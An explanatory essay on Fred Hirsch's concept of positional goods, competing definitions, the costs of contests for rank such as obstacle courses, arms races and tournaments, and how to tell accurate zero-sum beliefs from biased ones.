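# Positional goods and genuine rivalry: when zero-sum perception is accurate

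## What did Fred Hirsch mean by a positional good?

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for scarce goods whose supply hardly grows, whatever the rest of the economy does. The post of party leader is an example. A party has one leader however rich its members become, so if Ana gets the post, Ben does not. Bread is not a positional good, because its supply can grow with the economy. As farms and bakeries produce more per hour of work, bread gets cheaper relative to wages, and in time nearly everybody can have as much as they want without taking any from their neighbours.

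A zero-sum game is a situation in which the parties' gains and losses always add up to zero, so their interests are fully opposed. The philosopher Yvette Drissen stresses in *A Losing Game* that one party must lose exactly what the other gains. A zero-sum belief, which may be true or false, is the belief that one party's gain is another's loss. Zero-sum bias is the tendency to judge a situation zero-sum when it is not. Someone who thinks that a neighbour's second loaf must leave another family hungry is probably showing the bias. Ben is right to think that Ana's victory kept him from the leadership, because a party has only one leader.

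### The puzzle

Hirsch was three when his family left Vienna for London in 1934, according to the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. He studied at the London School of Economics, became financial editor of *The Economist*, and spent six years in Washington as an adviser to the International Monetary Fund. He developed the book at Nuffield College, Oxford, and then took a chair at the University of Warwick. He died of motor neurone disease in January 1978, aged forty-six.

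The title refers to the social limits that Hirsch thought rich societies had already run into. Others at the time argued that growth would soon hit physical limits because oil and other raw materials would run out, which Hirsch thought was the wrong worry. In CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?*, his son Donald describes the book in these terms, as a reaction to that argument.

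Hirsch wanted to explain why people in rich countries kept wanting growth although its results kept disappointing them. He called this the paradox of affluence and linked it to two other puzzles. The first was why people argued so fiercely over who gets what when a larger output could supposedly make everyone better off. *Progress on Tiptoe* (Emerich, 1977), a review for the Harvard student newspaper, opens with this puzzle, the growing concern with "dividing the pie". The second puzzle was why societies devoted to individual freedom kept handing more and more tasks to the state.

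As the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs it in *What is a positional good?*, Hirsch's argument is roughly that growth first satisfies basic wants such as food, clothes and shelter. People then turn to things that used to be out of reach, such as a house in a green suburb, a cottage in the country or a job in charge of other people. Many of these things are in nearly fixed supply, so when more people have the money to pursue them, the result is more crowding and competition. Hirsch compared this to a crowd of spectators: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better."

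The same argument explains conflict over distribution. While growth was supplying basic goods such as food, people had little reason to mind who got more, since everyone would have more the next year. Once people mostly want things that growth cannot multiply, they can gain only by getting a larger share. The argument does not assume that people care more about status as they get richer, and the Norwegian discussion paper *Are there social limits to growth?* finds no a priori reason to expect that they will.

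### What growth can multiply and what it cannot

Hirsch divided the economy into a material part and a positional part. The material economy is all the output that workers can keep producing more of per hour without buyers seeing a drop in quality. It includes most physical goods, and services that machines or new techniques can take over. The positional economy includes goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense", or that get worse through crowding as more people use them.

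A single product can be partly material and partly positional. In reflections that the University of Ferrara published alongside the biography, Donald Hirsch recalls that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced it would put all its course materials on the web for anyone to use, but took care to add that this was not the same as an MIT education. Copying a lecture costs nothing, so lectures belong to the material economy, but places at MIT can't be copied and are therefore positional.

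Every good with a price is scarce in the ordinary sense that people want more of it than there is. This ordinary scarcity reflects what a society can produce today, and it eases as techniques improve. Hirsch had in mind three sorts of scarcity that do not ease in this way.

Physical scarcity is the simplest. Rembrandt will not paint any more Rembrandts, and nobody can manufacture a natural landscape.

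Direct social scarcity arises when people enjoy a thing because few others have it, as with a status symbol. The more copies a factory makes of a prestigious watch, the less status each one gives its owner. If it made a million, wearing the watch would no longer confer status.

In incidental social scarcity, by contrast, people want the good for itself rather than for its exclusivity, but other people's use of it gets in the way. Drivers want to get to work, for example, and each extra car slows the rest. Another of Hirsch's examples is the undiscovered resort. Once enough tourists have found it, it no longer offers what they came for, even if the beach is as beautiful as before. He also put leadership in this category, because he thought people enjoy a leading post less when they share it.

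These categories overlap. A painting's physical scarcity is often what makes it useful as a status symbol, and a change of fashion can make an old object scarce even if nobody wanted it last year. The overlap does little harm to the main idea, which depends on the feature all the categories share. Tyssedal uses that feature to define a positional good, which Hirsch never quite did, as a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and at least if its quality is to be maintained.

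The word "nearly" is needed because a suburb can usually take a few more houses before it stops being leafy. The time limit is needed because a government can build a second road, given enough time. The word "scarce" excludes air and seawater, which are finite but so plentiful that people don't have to compete for them. The fixed supply of a good also hardly matters if something else does the job equally well and its makers can produce plenty of it. Hirsch was not perfectly consistent about these qualifications. In one place he wrote as though the positional economy were completely static, but most of his own examples need the looser version.

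Governments can create this kind of scarcity. Donald Hirsch points out that if countries agreed on a strict permanent ceiling for carbon emissions, the right to emit would become a positional good. The treaty would create the limit, which would last as long as the treaty did.

Hirsch's definition is about supply, but the goods are called "positional" because when supply cannot expand to meet demand, who gets them depends on where people rank in the distribution of something else, usually income. If there are three attractive jobs, they go to the three best-qualified applicants, and the fourth misses out even if she is better qualified than someone hired the year before.

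Many readers have taken Hirsch to be writing about snobbery, but Tyssedal's reading fits the text better. Hirsch explicitly contrasted the "baubles and trinkets" that Adam Smith saw people chasing with the modern pursuit of "scarcities desired in their own right". His list of positional goods includes the foreshore that gives access to the sea, which people mostly want because they like the sea. Claassen (2009), in *Scarcity*, instead groups him with economists who explain endless wants by the pursuit of status, and mentions only his two social scarcities. The dictionary entry *positional economy* describes people as enjoying such goods partly for their exclusiveness, and its examples include front seats at the opera.

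### Crowding, auctions and longer obstacle courses

If more people want a positional good than can have it, something has to give. Hirsch described three ways in which this happens.

The first is crowding, which occurs when nothing restricts access. His main example is the suburb. A family moves out of the city for quiet streets and nearby fields. Other families do the same, and the streets fill up. Developers then build another suburb further out, where the fields were. Each family chose sensibly between the city and the suburb as they were at the time, but together their choices produced a place that none of them had chosen. Hirsch called this the "tyranny of small decisions".

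Where property rights or zoning rules do restrict access, it goes to the highest bidders, as in an auction. Hirsch's example is land for leisure. Suppose ten families each want one of two lakeside cottages. The price rises until only two families are still bidding, so it is roughly set by what the third-keenest family can pay. If everyone's income doubles, that family can bid about twice as much, so the price roughly doubles and the same two families get the cottages. The other eight have twice the income but still no cottage.

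One family can still improve its chances by earning more than the others, so the auction also affects how much people work. If all ten families work longer hours for the sake of the lake, none gets ahead of the others and they all have less free time to spend there. Donald Hirsch saw something similar among two-income couples in London, who bid against each other for well-placed houses and a limited supply of cleaners and nannies. Once most couples had two incomes, a couple with one could not keep up. Rationing can also shift from crowding to price, as it did on London's roads when the city introduced its congestion charge.

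The third process, screening, is the one Hirsch applied to leading jobs. Employers with too many suitable applicants raise the entry requirements. Applicants respond by studying longer, and employers then raise the requirements again. Hirsch called this a lengthening of the obstacle course.

Suppose there are always 100 leading posts, and at first 200 people take a three-year degree and apply for them. Then universities expand, and 400 graduates apply. Half of them add a two-year master's to stand out. Employers begin to consider only applicants with a master's, so eventually everyone takes one.

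| Stage | Candidates | Total years of study | Years of study per post | Chance of a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 with a degree | 600 | 6 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 400 with a degree | 1,200 | 12 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 400 with a degree, 200 of them with a master's | 1,600 | 16 | 1 in 2 with a master's, none without |
| 4 | 400 with a degree and a master's | 2,000 | 20 | 1 in 4 |

A graduate at stage 2 has a one in four chance of a post and expects a master's to double it, so she would be foolish not to enrol. At stage 3, graduates without a master's have no chance, so they enrol too. By stage 4 there are still only 100 posts and everyone's odds are back to what they were at stage 2, but the group has spent another 800 years in classrooms. No candidate can opt out alone, because anyone who stops at the first degree won't get a post.

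How much of the 800 years is waste depends on what the students learned. If the second degree makes them better at the work, the public benefits, and some people enjoy studying. The table also leaves out a possible gain between stages 1 and 2, when wider access may have let in able people who previously had no chance to apply. Donald Hirsch raises this objection to his father's account more generally. If modern economies need skilled people everywhere and not only at the top, then more education can make whole countries richer, and education is neither a zero-sum game nor purely a positional good. But he also thinks that employers keep using qualifications as a filter past the point where they reveal anything about a person's fitness for the job. The same degree can have both effects, and the table describes only the filtering.

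### One term, three definitions

The term "positional good" now has at least three meanings, and Hirsch's is no longer the usual one.

Among economists, the most influential definition is Robert Frank's. He calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on comparison with others in its category. *Are Positional Externalities Different from Other Externalities?* (Frank 2004) gives the example of a nice suit, which is one that compares well with the suits other people nearby are wearing. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank reports that most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000. But most would take four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. So housing is positional in his sense and holiday time is not,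 or at least much less so. Tyssedal suggests calling such things comparative goods, which is clearer and leaves "positional good" free for Hirsch's meaning.

Philosophers mostly follow a third definition, by which a good is positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution. Harry Brighouse (2004) gave this definition in *More on Positional Goods*, a blog post with the abstract of a draft that he and Adam Swift published two years later. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, which people use to compete with others. A decent lawyer is worth much less when the other side has hired a brilliant one. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, gives the purer case of the soprano Maria Callas, who demanded that opera houses pay her one dollar more than their second-highest-paid singer.

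This sounds close to Frank's definition, but the two differ. In Tyssedal's example, a pair of headphones sounds worse once its owner has tried a better pair. The comparison lowers the headphones' value regardless of how the owner ranks among other headphone owners.

For Hirsch, a beachfront house is positional because nobody can make more beachfront, and a buyer's relative income decides whether she gets any. It remains positional in his sense even if she only wants to swim before breakfast and values the house equally whether all her friends have one or none do. On Frank's definition, it would then be a poor example of a positional good, unless she also judged her house by the size of the one next door. Brighouse and Swift would also require its value to her to depend on other people's holdings, through where her house places her among the owners. Drissen, who uses this example to compare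 Hirsch with the philosophers, observes that the same house can qualify under Hirsch's definition and theirs for different reasons.

Universities can expand, so an ordinary degree is not in fixed supply. For Hirsch, it is mainly a means of competing for top jobs, which are. (Degrees from a few elite universities are different, because places there are limited.) For Brighouse and Swift, however, an ordinary degree is a model case of a positional good, since how much a master's helps Ana in the labour market depends on how many of her rivals have one. Frank similarly counts good schools among his comparative goods, because "good" here means better than the others.

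The most desirable comparative goods are also positional goods in Hirsch's sense, because economic growth can't increase the share of goods that rank at the top. However many houses a country builds, only a tenth of them can be in the best tenth.

Tyssedal argues that the choice of definition matters, using an argument from Brighouse and Swift as his example. They hold that taking some of a positional good away from those who have most improves, in some respect, the absolute position of those who have least. If the value of my education depends on my place in the distribution, then reducing yours should raise the value of mine. Tyssedal asks us to imagine ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the gaps in education shrink but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If the gaps disappear, employers have to choose in some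 other way, but there are still three jobs, and the new method may or may not favour the people who used to come last.

He is right about the jobs, but he goes too far when he adds that cutting education down would not make anyone better off in any other way. By Hirsch's own account, the obstacle course takes a lot of time and resources. The people in fourth to ninth place studied for jobs they did not get, and a shorter course would have saved them some years. This benefit is different from the one Brighouse and Swift had in mind, and it does nothing for the person in tenth place, who had the least education to begin with.

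### Competition without status-seeking

Tyssedal's most far-reaching claim is that limited supply alone is enough to produce wasteful competition. Frank's analysis starts with people who care how their possessions compare with those of others. Tyssedal thinks Hirsch had seen that the competition can arise even among people who don't care about this.

Imagine a town of a thousand households with ten houses on the beach. A few hundred households would love to live there because they like swimming, not because they envy anyone or want to impress them. To outbid their neighbours they need more money than their neighbours have, so some people work longer hours or take a second job they would otherwise have refused. If enough of them do so, the price goes up and much the same people end up on the beach. The town's loss is the evenings people gave up to keep the place in the bidding they would have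 had anyway, not the higher price, which goes to the sellers.

Tyssedal's argument for this is conceptual. He does not measure how much wasteful competition comes from fixed supply and how much from comparison, and he offers the idea for economists to test. If he is right, preaching against envy will do less good than its preachers hope, because the townspeople aren't envious.

Frank might mostly agree. His 2005 paper plays down envy as the cause of these races and puts more weight on important things that people can get only by outspending others. His example is a family that must match its neighbours' spending on housing or send its children to a below-average school. Such a family may not care what the neighbours think of its house. It wants a place in a good school, and in most towns those places are limited.

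## Are contests for rank really zero-sum, and what do they cost?

When a family outbids its neighbours for a house near a good school, it moves up the local ranking and another family moves down. Whether the contest is zero-sum depends on whether we count only the families' ranks or also what they give up to get them.

### The arithmetic of rank

A contest for rank is zero-sum if only places are counted. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2026) measures a person's status as the share of people ranked below her plus half the share tied with her. In a small group, the tied share includes the person herself.

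In a group of four people with no ties in rank, the lowest has nobody below her and makes up a quarter of the group herself, so her status is half of 1/4, or 1/8. The next has a quarter of the group below her, so her status is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The other two get 5/8 and 7/8. The four numbers add up to 2, so the average is 1/2.

If the lowest person overtakes everyone, she gains 6/8 and each of the others loses 2/8. If the top two tie, each has half the group below her and half level with her, so both get 3/4, midway between 5/8 and 7/8. If all four tie, everyone gets 1/2. The average is always 1/2, because each pair of people divides a fixed amount of status and reordering the group doesn't change the number of pairs. In a group of four, the higher person in a pair gets 1/4 and the lower gets nothing, or each gets 1/8 if they tie.

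The result for ties depends on counting half the people at the same level. Xiao mentions another measure from the literature, which gives everyone in a tie the status of the lowest place they share. Under that measure, a tie for first among the four would leave both winners with 5/8, and the group's total would fall from 2 to 1¾. Arithmetic alone can't determine whether a school that awards two first prizes divides the same amount of honour between the winners or reduces the total.

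### A fixed prize and a wasteful contest

Now suppose two rivals want a prize worth 10 that only one can have, and each can make an effort that costs 3. If only one makes the effort, she wins. If both or neither do, a coin toss decides.

| Who makes the effort | Expected payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| One | 7 and 0 | 7 |
| Both | 2 and 2 | 4 |

Each rival does better by making the effort, expecting 7 rather than 5 if the other holds back and 2 rather than 0 if she doesn't. So both make it and expect 2 each, when they could have expected 5 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. No agreement can help both sides in a two-person zero-sum game, but here a mutual promise to hold back would leave each rival 3 better off. The promise would have to be binding, because each could gain 2 by breaking it. Compared with tossing the coin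 at the start, the contest is negative-sum, even though the prize is the same size.

The waste can be much larger than in the table. Effort is worthwhile for each rival at any cost below 5, so at a cost of 4.90 the two would together spend 9.80 competing for a prize worth 10. At a cost of 6, neither would make the effort.

### Drissen's case for "win-lose"

Drissen thinks philosophers should stop calling positional competition zero-sum, even leaving aside the wasted effort, because the winner's gain would equal the loser's loss only by coincidence. If leading the party is Ana's lifelong dream and Ben would merely quite like it, she gains more by winning than he loses. Gains and losses can also differ for reasons other than taste. When rich households build bigger houses for a little extra prestige, prices in the area rise, and poorer families who have to move away may lose far more than the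 rich gained.

She concedes that pure status may be zero-sum, but nobody holds status in pure form. It comes with a house, a car or a job in which one can fire people, and these have value of their own. So she proposes the term "win-lose" for a contest in which one party can gain only if another loses, though the gain and the loss may differ in size.

The change of term affects moral verdicts. Someone who gives double weight to the losses of the worse-off must reject every zero-sum contest that the better-off win. If a rich winner gains 5 and a poor loser loses 5, the weighted loss is 10, which exceeds the gain. If the loser loses only 1, the weighted loss is 2, so the same person can accept the contest.

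Drissen's point about strength of desire matters more for judging contests than for predicting them. Game theory doesn't require a common scale for two people's satisfaction. If there are only two possible outcomes and Ana and Ben want opposite ones, a theorist can always choose units in which their payoffs cancel. This choice doesn't distort predictions of how they will campaign, but it doesn't help decide who ought to lead.

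"Win-lose" does not fit the whole contest either, because the two rivals in the table would both be better off if neither made the effort. Drissen holds that positional competition leaves no room for Pareto improvements, which are changes that help someone and hurt nobody. That is true of the leadership itself once the campaign is over, but not of the rivals' decision to compete. They have opposed interests in the prize and a common interest in limiting the effort they put into winning it.

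### Frank's arms races and his tax

Frank uses that common interest to argue for higher taxes. His 2005 paper compares household spending to an arms race between two nations that each divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Being poorer than a rival is unpleasant, but a country that is less well armed may lose its independence. So each buys more weapons, neither becomes safer, and both have less left for other things. If relative standing mattered equally in both areas, there would be no race, because the pain of falling behind in consumption would offset the appeal of having more weapons. Frank thinks housing resembles weapons and leisure resembles domestic consumption, so people buy too much house and take too little time off.

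Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, argues that contests for rank spread through what he calls an expenditure cascade. The richest families build bigger houses, which changes what the families just below them regard as a decent house, and so on down the income scale. He and two colleagues compared 181 American school districts, measuring inequality as the ratio of family earnings at the 95th percentile to median family earnings. Districts where this ratio was one point higher had median house prices more than $38,000 higher, after adjustment for median income, retired residents and school spending.

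His main example compares two Midwestern towns. Danville, Indiana, had a median income about $10,000 lower than Mount Vernon, Illinois, but its median house cost $130,900, compared with $62,280 in Mount Vernon, and its inequality ratio was more than twice as high. However, Danville is within commuting distance of Indianapolis, while Mount Vernon is small and rural. That could explain much of the difference in house prices without any cascade, and the analysis did not allow for distance from a big city.

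Frank's remedy resembles a charge on pollution, which makes polluters take account of the harm they do to others. A tax of 2.5 on effort would solve the two rivals' problem because both would hold back, and neither would have to pay it. A rival who made the effort alone would get 4.5, less than the 5 she could expect if both held back. If her rival made the effort, she would get −0.5 by doing the same and 0 by holding back.

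In *Paying for Expanded Care Provision*, Frank (2025) proposes replacing the US income tax with a steeply progressive tax on consumption. Each family would pay tax on its income minus its savings and a generous standard deduction, at a rate that rises with the amount left. He expects rich voters to resist because they imagine the tax would leave them poorer than their peers, as a divorce or a lost lawsuit would. But the tax would also take money from rival bidders, so the penthouses overlooking Central Park would go to the same people as before. The government could spend the revenue on care, medical research and infrastructure. Since foreign buyers would escape the tax, he would put a separate levy on them.

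McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, object that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities over time. Frank himself gives an example in his essay when he quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith on the extravagant car of 1958, with its air conditioning and power steering, and notes that nobody now considers these features luxuries. If spending by the rich pays for the early versions of things that everybody later uses, then taxing that spending has a drawback that the example of the two rivals leaves out.

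The case for restraint also depends on who is competing. In Xiao's model, some people value rank more than others or find it easier to compete. If very few of them are far ahead of the rest, putting everyone on the same level makes competitors better off on average, because they save more than they lose. If the distribution has a long upper tail, as incomes often do, strict ranking makes competitors better off on average, because the few at the top gain so much from standing apart, although those lower down still lose. Xiao suggests this may be one reason some school systems use lotteries for younger pupils while graduate schools select on merit.

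These results assume that whatever people put into competing is lost to them. If they instead pay for rank with money and share the proceeds equally, a full ranking is best for them on average in either case. A tax can return money this way, for instance through public services, but students can't recover the years they spend cramming.

### When competing for rank is useful

In the example so far, effort only helps to win the prize, but it often also produces something that other people want. Suppose each rival's effort gave customers a benefit worth 4. If both made the effort, the rivals would still lose 6 between them compared with restraint, but customers would gain 8. An agreement not to compete would then help the rivals but hurt their customers, as price-fixing does.

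*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) explains how an employer can use a contest for rank. In the model, two equally able workers each produce an output that depends on luck and effort, where effort means investing in skills early in a career. The employer announces two prizes in advance, and the worker with the higher output gets the larger one, however narrow the margin. This is a rank reward because it depends on beating someone else, not on reaching a set standard.

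Each worker keeps adding effort until the last unit costs her as much as it brings in:

cost of the last unit of effort = (winner's prize − loser's prize) × p

Here p is how much one more unit of effort raises her chance of winning when the two workers are level. Her effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes, not on their size. Suppose one more unit of effort raises her chance of winning by 5 percentage points and produces output worth 10. With a gap of 200, that unit is worth 5% of 200, or 10, to her, so she works as hard as her output justifies. A wider gap would push her to work harder than that, and a competing employer could attract her with a narrower one. Both workers make the same effort, and luck decides who wins. Lazear and Rosen conclude that a tournament can be as efficient as paying for each piece of work if workers are neutral about risk.

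The model is one way to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, even though her skills have barely changed. In the model, the salary is a prize, meant largely to motivate the people still competing for it.

An employer can often get the same result without making workers compete. Lazear and Rosen show that a bonus for meeting a fixed standard can produce the same effort, so tournaments have the advantage when it is cheaper to rank workers than to measure each one's output. Tournaments also help when luck affects everyone alike. If a recession hits all of a firm's sales staff, comparing them with each other cancels out its effect. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, find that the best tournament outperforms the best individual contracts when such shared shocks vary enough, but individual contracts do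 better when there are none.

Rank rewards also give workers a reason to make their rivals do worse. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, tested this with professional vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. Small groups competed under prize schemes with the same total payout but a small, medium or large pay gap between the winner and the rest. Either an impartial expert or the packers judged the quantity and quality of the work. After trying two schemes, each packer chose one of them for a final round.

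Bigger gaps between prizes made people pack more, though less carefully. When the expert did the judging, nearly all the packers preferred the more unequal scheme. When they judged each other, a bigger gap led to much more false counting and unfair marking, which offset the gain in output. Most of them then chose the more equal scheme, even in a version where the unequal one offered more prize money. Since the same kind of workers welcomed inequality under a fair judge, their objection was to sabotage rather than to competition.

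### Do people care about rank itself?

The packers were competing for money, but other researchers have studied whether people want a high rank for its own sake. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income, which was still more than others earned. Concern about position was strongest for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and weakest for holidays, which fits Frank's contrast between housing and leisure.

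The respondents were a small and unusual group, and their choices had no real consequences for them. The income question also doesn't isolate a taste for rank. Someone who earns half as much as everybody else will be outbid for every house near a good school, however cheap ordinary goods are. The kind of competition Hirsch described could therefore lead people to choose the lower income even if they don't care about rank for its own sake.

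Norwegian tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so anyone could look up what a neighbour earned. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) found that this change widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29 per cent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. The website changed what people knew about one another's incomes without changing the incomes themselves, though the study cannot fully separate the effect of privately comparing incomes from the effect of having one's own income visible to others.

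A laboratory experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of rank. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid participants a flat wage, so a higher rank earned them no extra money. People worked harder on average when they learned how they compared with others. Some also paid to sabotage others' work or to inflate their own results.

*Priority and Position* cites 2008 work by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers as evidence against a strong effect, since it found that a person's place in the national income distribution has little effect on life satisfaction. One possible answer is that people compare themselves with those close to them. Frank cites a study of American women which found that those whose sister's husband earned more than their own husband were 16 to 25 per cent more likely than others to seek paid work.

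Stevenson and Wolfers's findings cast more doubt on another of Frank's claims, that his tax would be nearly painless. This would be true only if, beyond a point that rich countries passed long ago, general increases in most private consumption did little for well-being. Frank wrote in 2025 that "no one in the scientific community seriously questions this premise". But Stevenson and Wolfers had already found that life satisfaction tends to rise with national income, with no clear point at which the gains stop, and Frank calls the literature "contentious" earlier in the same essay.

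### Does status-seeking grow with wealth?

Hirsch wrote that as average consumption rises, people's satisfaction depends more and more on what others consume. His claim seems to follow from the idea that a rich person gets little from more comfort, while status stays as scarce as ever. In *Are there social limits to growth?*, the economists Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg reply that status also becomes harder to gain, because moving ahead of the neighbours takes more consumption when the neighbours have more.

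In their model everyone is identical and consumes an amount c. Status is a person's own consumption divided by the average, so it always ends up at 1. Utility is

U = (c^g − 1)/g + (s^g − 1)/g,

where s is status and g is a number below 1 that reflects how well status and consumption can replace each other. An extra unit of consumption adds c^(g−1) to utility directly. It also raises status by 1/c, and since a unit of status is worth 1 when s is 1, it adds 1/c through status. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the weight of status relative to direct consumption:

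c^(−g)

The relative weight of status rises with consumption, c, only if g is negative, which means that consumption is a poor substitute for status. Suppose consumption rises from 1 to 4. If g is −1/2, the relative weight of status doubles. If g is 1/2, it halves, because people switch to consumption as status gets more expensive. If g is 0, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, it stays the same.

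The model shows that Hirsch's conclusion needs an extra assumption, though it does not establish which case is realistic. Poor societies can also spend heavily on status, according to the paper. Among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, a chief might burn blankets or a canoe at a ceremony called a potlatch, and a rival who could not soon destroy as much lost his influence. Hirsch's argument about beaches and leading jobs is unaffected, because it does not depend on a taste for status.

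### Can people choose another ranking?

Freiman argues in *Priority and Position* that the amount of social standing is not fixed, because people seek it in different groups. Philosophers care about publishing in good journals, athletes about winning championships, and other people about their place in a softball league or a pub quiz. People also tend to value most what they are good at. A richer society can support more of these groups, so growth can give people more self-respect even if their place in the income distribution stays the same.

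This is consistent with the rank arithmetic. Suppose four people take part in four rankings and each comes first in a different one. The average status in every ranking is still 1/2. But if each person cares only about the ranking she leads, each has a status of 7/8 by her own standard.

Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, replies that success in one group may not bring acceptance in society at large. A Paralympic champion may be proud of her medal and still face prejudice outside the stadium. People cannot always choose which ranking determines how others treat them. Frank's 2004 lecture retells a newspaper report about a thirteen-year-old in a wealthy Illinois town. Her classmates called her "trailer girl" and mocked her clothes, and joining a chess club would not have stopped them.

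Freiman's other objection is that education is less positional than Brighouse and Swift suppose. In his example, Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a research job. Donna then finds a cure for cancer, wins new funding and hires Mary for a better job than the one she lost. Donna's education has improved Mary's prospects, even though Mary is still the less educated of the two. Freiman also points out that apples aren't positional goods just because their supply is fixed at any given moment and a rich shopper can outbid a poor one, since farmers can grow more. The journalist Timothy Lee, in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, similarly argues that good jobs are scarce in Hirsch's sense mainly at the very top. There can be only 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but the number of companies in the economy is not fixed.

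Cass accepts that growth can create better jobs for people with less education, but doubts that every privilege at the top contributes to this. He also thinks good jobs may stay scarce for the foreseeable future. Freiman allows for this by distinguishing goods that are positional in principle from those that are positional in practice because growth comes too slowly to help. For example, if Donna's discovery takes thirty years, Mary will have retired before it can create a job for her.

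## How can a correct zero-sum belief be told from a biased one?

Mary knew Donna had beaten her to the research job because there was one job and both had applied. People often have less evidence when they judge whether someone else's success leaves less for them. In *Zero-sum bias*, Meegan (2010) tested how students at the University of Guelph in Canada make this judgement about grades.

The university's rules forbid instructors to ration high grades. Instructors grade each piece of work against a fixed standard, so if all the students do excellent work, they should all get an A. In the first experiment, 556 students imagined a course in which 20 people each give a graded presentation. They saw a chart of the first 19 grades and predicted the twentieth. Half saw mostly high grades, and the other half saw grades spread evenly around the middle.

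Under a fixed standard, a run of high grades is good news for the last presenter, since it suggests an easy task or a generous marker. Yet the students who saw the high grades made gloomier predictions. The test statistics in the paper imply these counts:

| First 19 grades | Predicted A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly high | 32 | 107 | 73 | 48 | 18 |
| Evenly spread | 54 | 147 | 65 | 7 | 5 |

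Of the students who saw mostly high grades, about a quarter predicted a D or an F, compared with 4 per cent of the other students. Half of the high-grade group still predicted an A or a B, so the bias was far from universal.

In the second experiment, with 308 students, the unusual chart showed mostly low grades. Anyone who thought the number of high grades was fixed should have expected to get one, because most of them were still available. Although the students were wary of other people's gains, they did not expect to benefit from other people's losses. Sixteen of those who saw the low grades predicted a D, compared with four in the comparison group, which makes sense if the marker is harsh.

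In the third experiment, 368 students saw the mostly high grades, and half of them also got a reminder of the grading rules. The reminder made predictions of low grades less common, so the error came at least partly from students not having the rules in mind.

The pessimistic prediction would have been right at a university that grades on a curve and fixes the number of each grade. If the instructor can give only five As and has already given five, the last presenter won't get one. Meegan notes that relative grading like this is common in the United States. The only way to tell whether the belief is biased or correct is therefore to check the university's grading rules.

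Knowing what prompted a zero-sum belief does not show whether it is correct either. In *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, Davidai and Tepper (2023) review the research and trace such beliefs to threat, scarcity and a lack of careful thought. But the scarcity may be real or imagined, and if it is real, the belief may be true.

### Four questions to ask of a contest

The first step is to identify what is limited: a stock, a number of places or a rank. Meegan describes his two children quarrelling over who got more of a sliced apple when there are eleven more apples in the kitchen. The sliced apple is a fixed stock, but the household's supply is much larger. A theatre has a fixed number of places, which matters only once it sells out. Rank is limited however much there is of everything else, because only one person can come first outright.

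A single contest can involve more than one of these. Guelph doesn't limit the number of As, but As, like degrees, help students compete for careers with limited places. So a student is wrong to think that her classmates' As will keep her from getting one, but she may well be right that they make hers less useful.

Researchers can also overlook scarce rewards. Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz (2025), in *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations*, asked people about an imaginary company that rates its staff against expectations rather than against each other. They treat calling this system zero-sum as a mistake. Any number of employees can receive a high rating, but the rewards for one include promotions, and few companies can promote everyone.

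A limit may also be temporary, so it helps to ask how long the contest will last and whether supply would respond. If 120 households are looking for flats in a town with 100 vacant ones, 20 will go without this year, and a household that finds a flat has probably kept another from getting one. If builders then add 20 flats, the belief that one household's gain is another's loss will be false in two years, though it still holds for families who need a home now.

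Whether a rivalry is zero-sum also depends on who is counted, because outsiders may gain or lose from it. When two builders bid to repair a school roof, one wins the contract and the other loses it, but the school gains because it pays less. If the winner works through the night to finish on time, the neighbours lose sleep.

The last question is whether the parties value things differently, because if they do, both can gain from trade even when the stock is fixed. Suppose a brother and sister inherit six books and six records. She values each book at 3 and each record at 1, and he values them the other way round.

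| Division | Value to her | Value to him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three books and three records each | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| All the books to her, all the records to him | 18 | 18 | 36 |

Each of them is better off by 6, although nobody has produced another book or record. No further exchange would help both. If he now handed her a record, for example, she would gain 1 and he would lose 3. So both sides can gain from trading a fixed stock of items until the items reach the people who value them most. If the two had identical tastes and valued every extra item equally, they would have had nothing to gain by trading.

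People often miss such gains. Negotiation researchers call this the fixed-pie bias, the assumption that the other side's interests are opposed to one's own even when they are not. According to Davidai and Tepper, people also tend to think buyers benefit from a sale less often than sellers do, but they are less inclined to see barter as a win for one side and a loss for the other. This fits poorly with the theory that zero-sum beliefs are simply left over from human evolution, since our ancestors' trade was more like barter than like cash sales.

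### Measuring who loses

Researchers can sometimes measure whether one group's gains come at another's expense. In 2007 the French government began paying private agencies to give unemployed graduates intensive help with finding work. People who get such help usually find jobs sooner than similar people who don't, which makes the schemes look successful, but they may be taking jobs that the others would have got.

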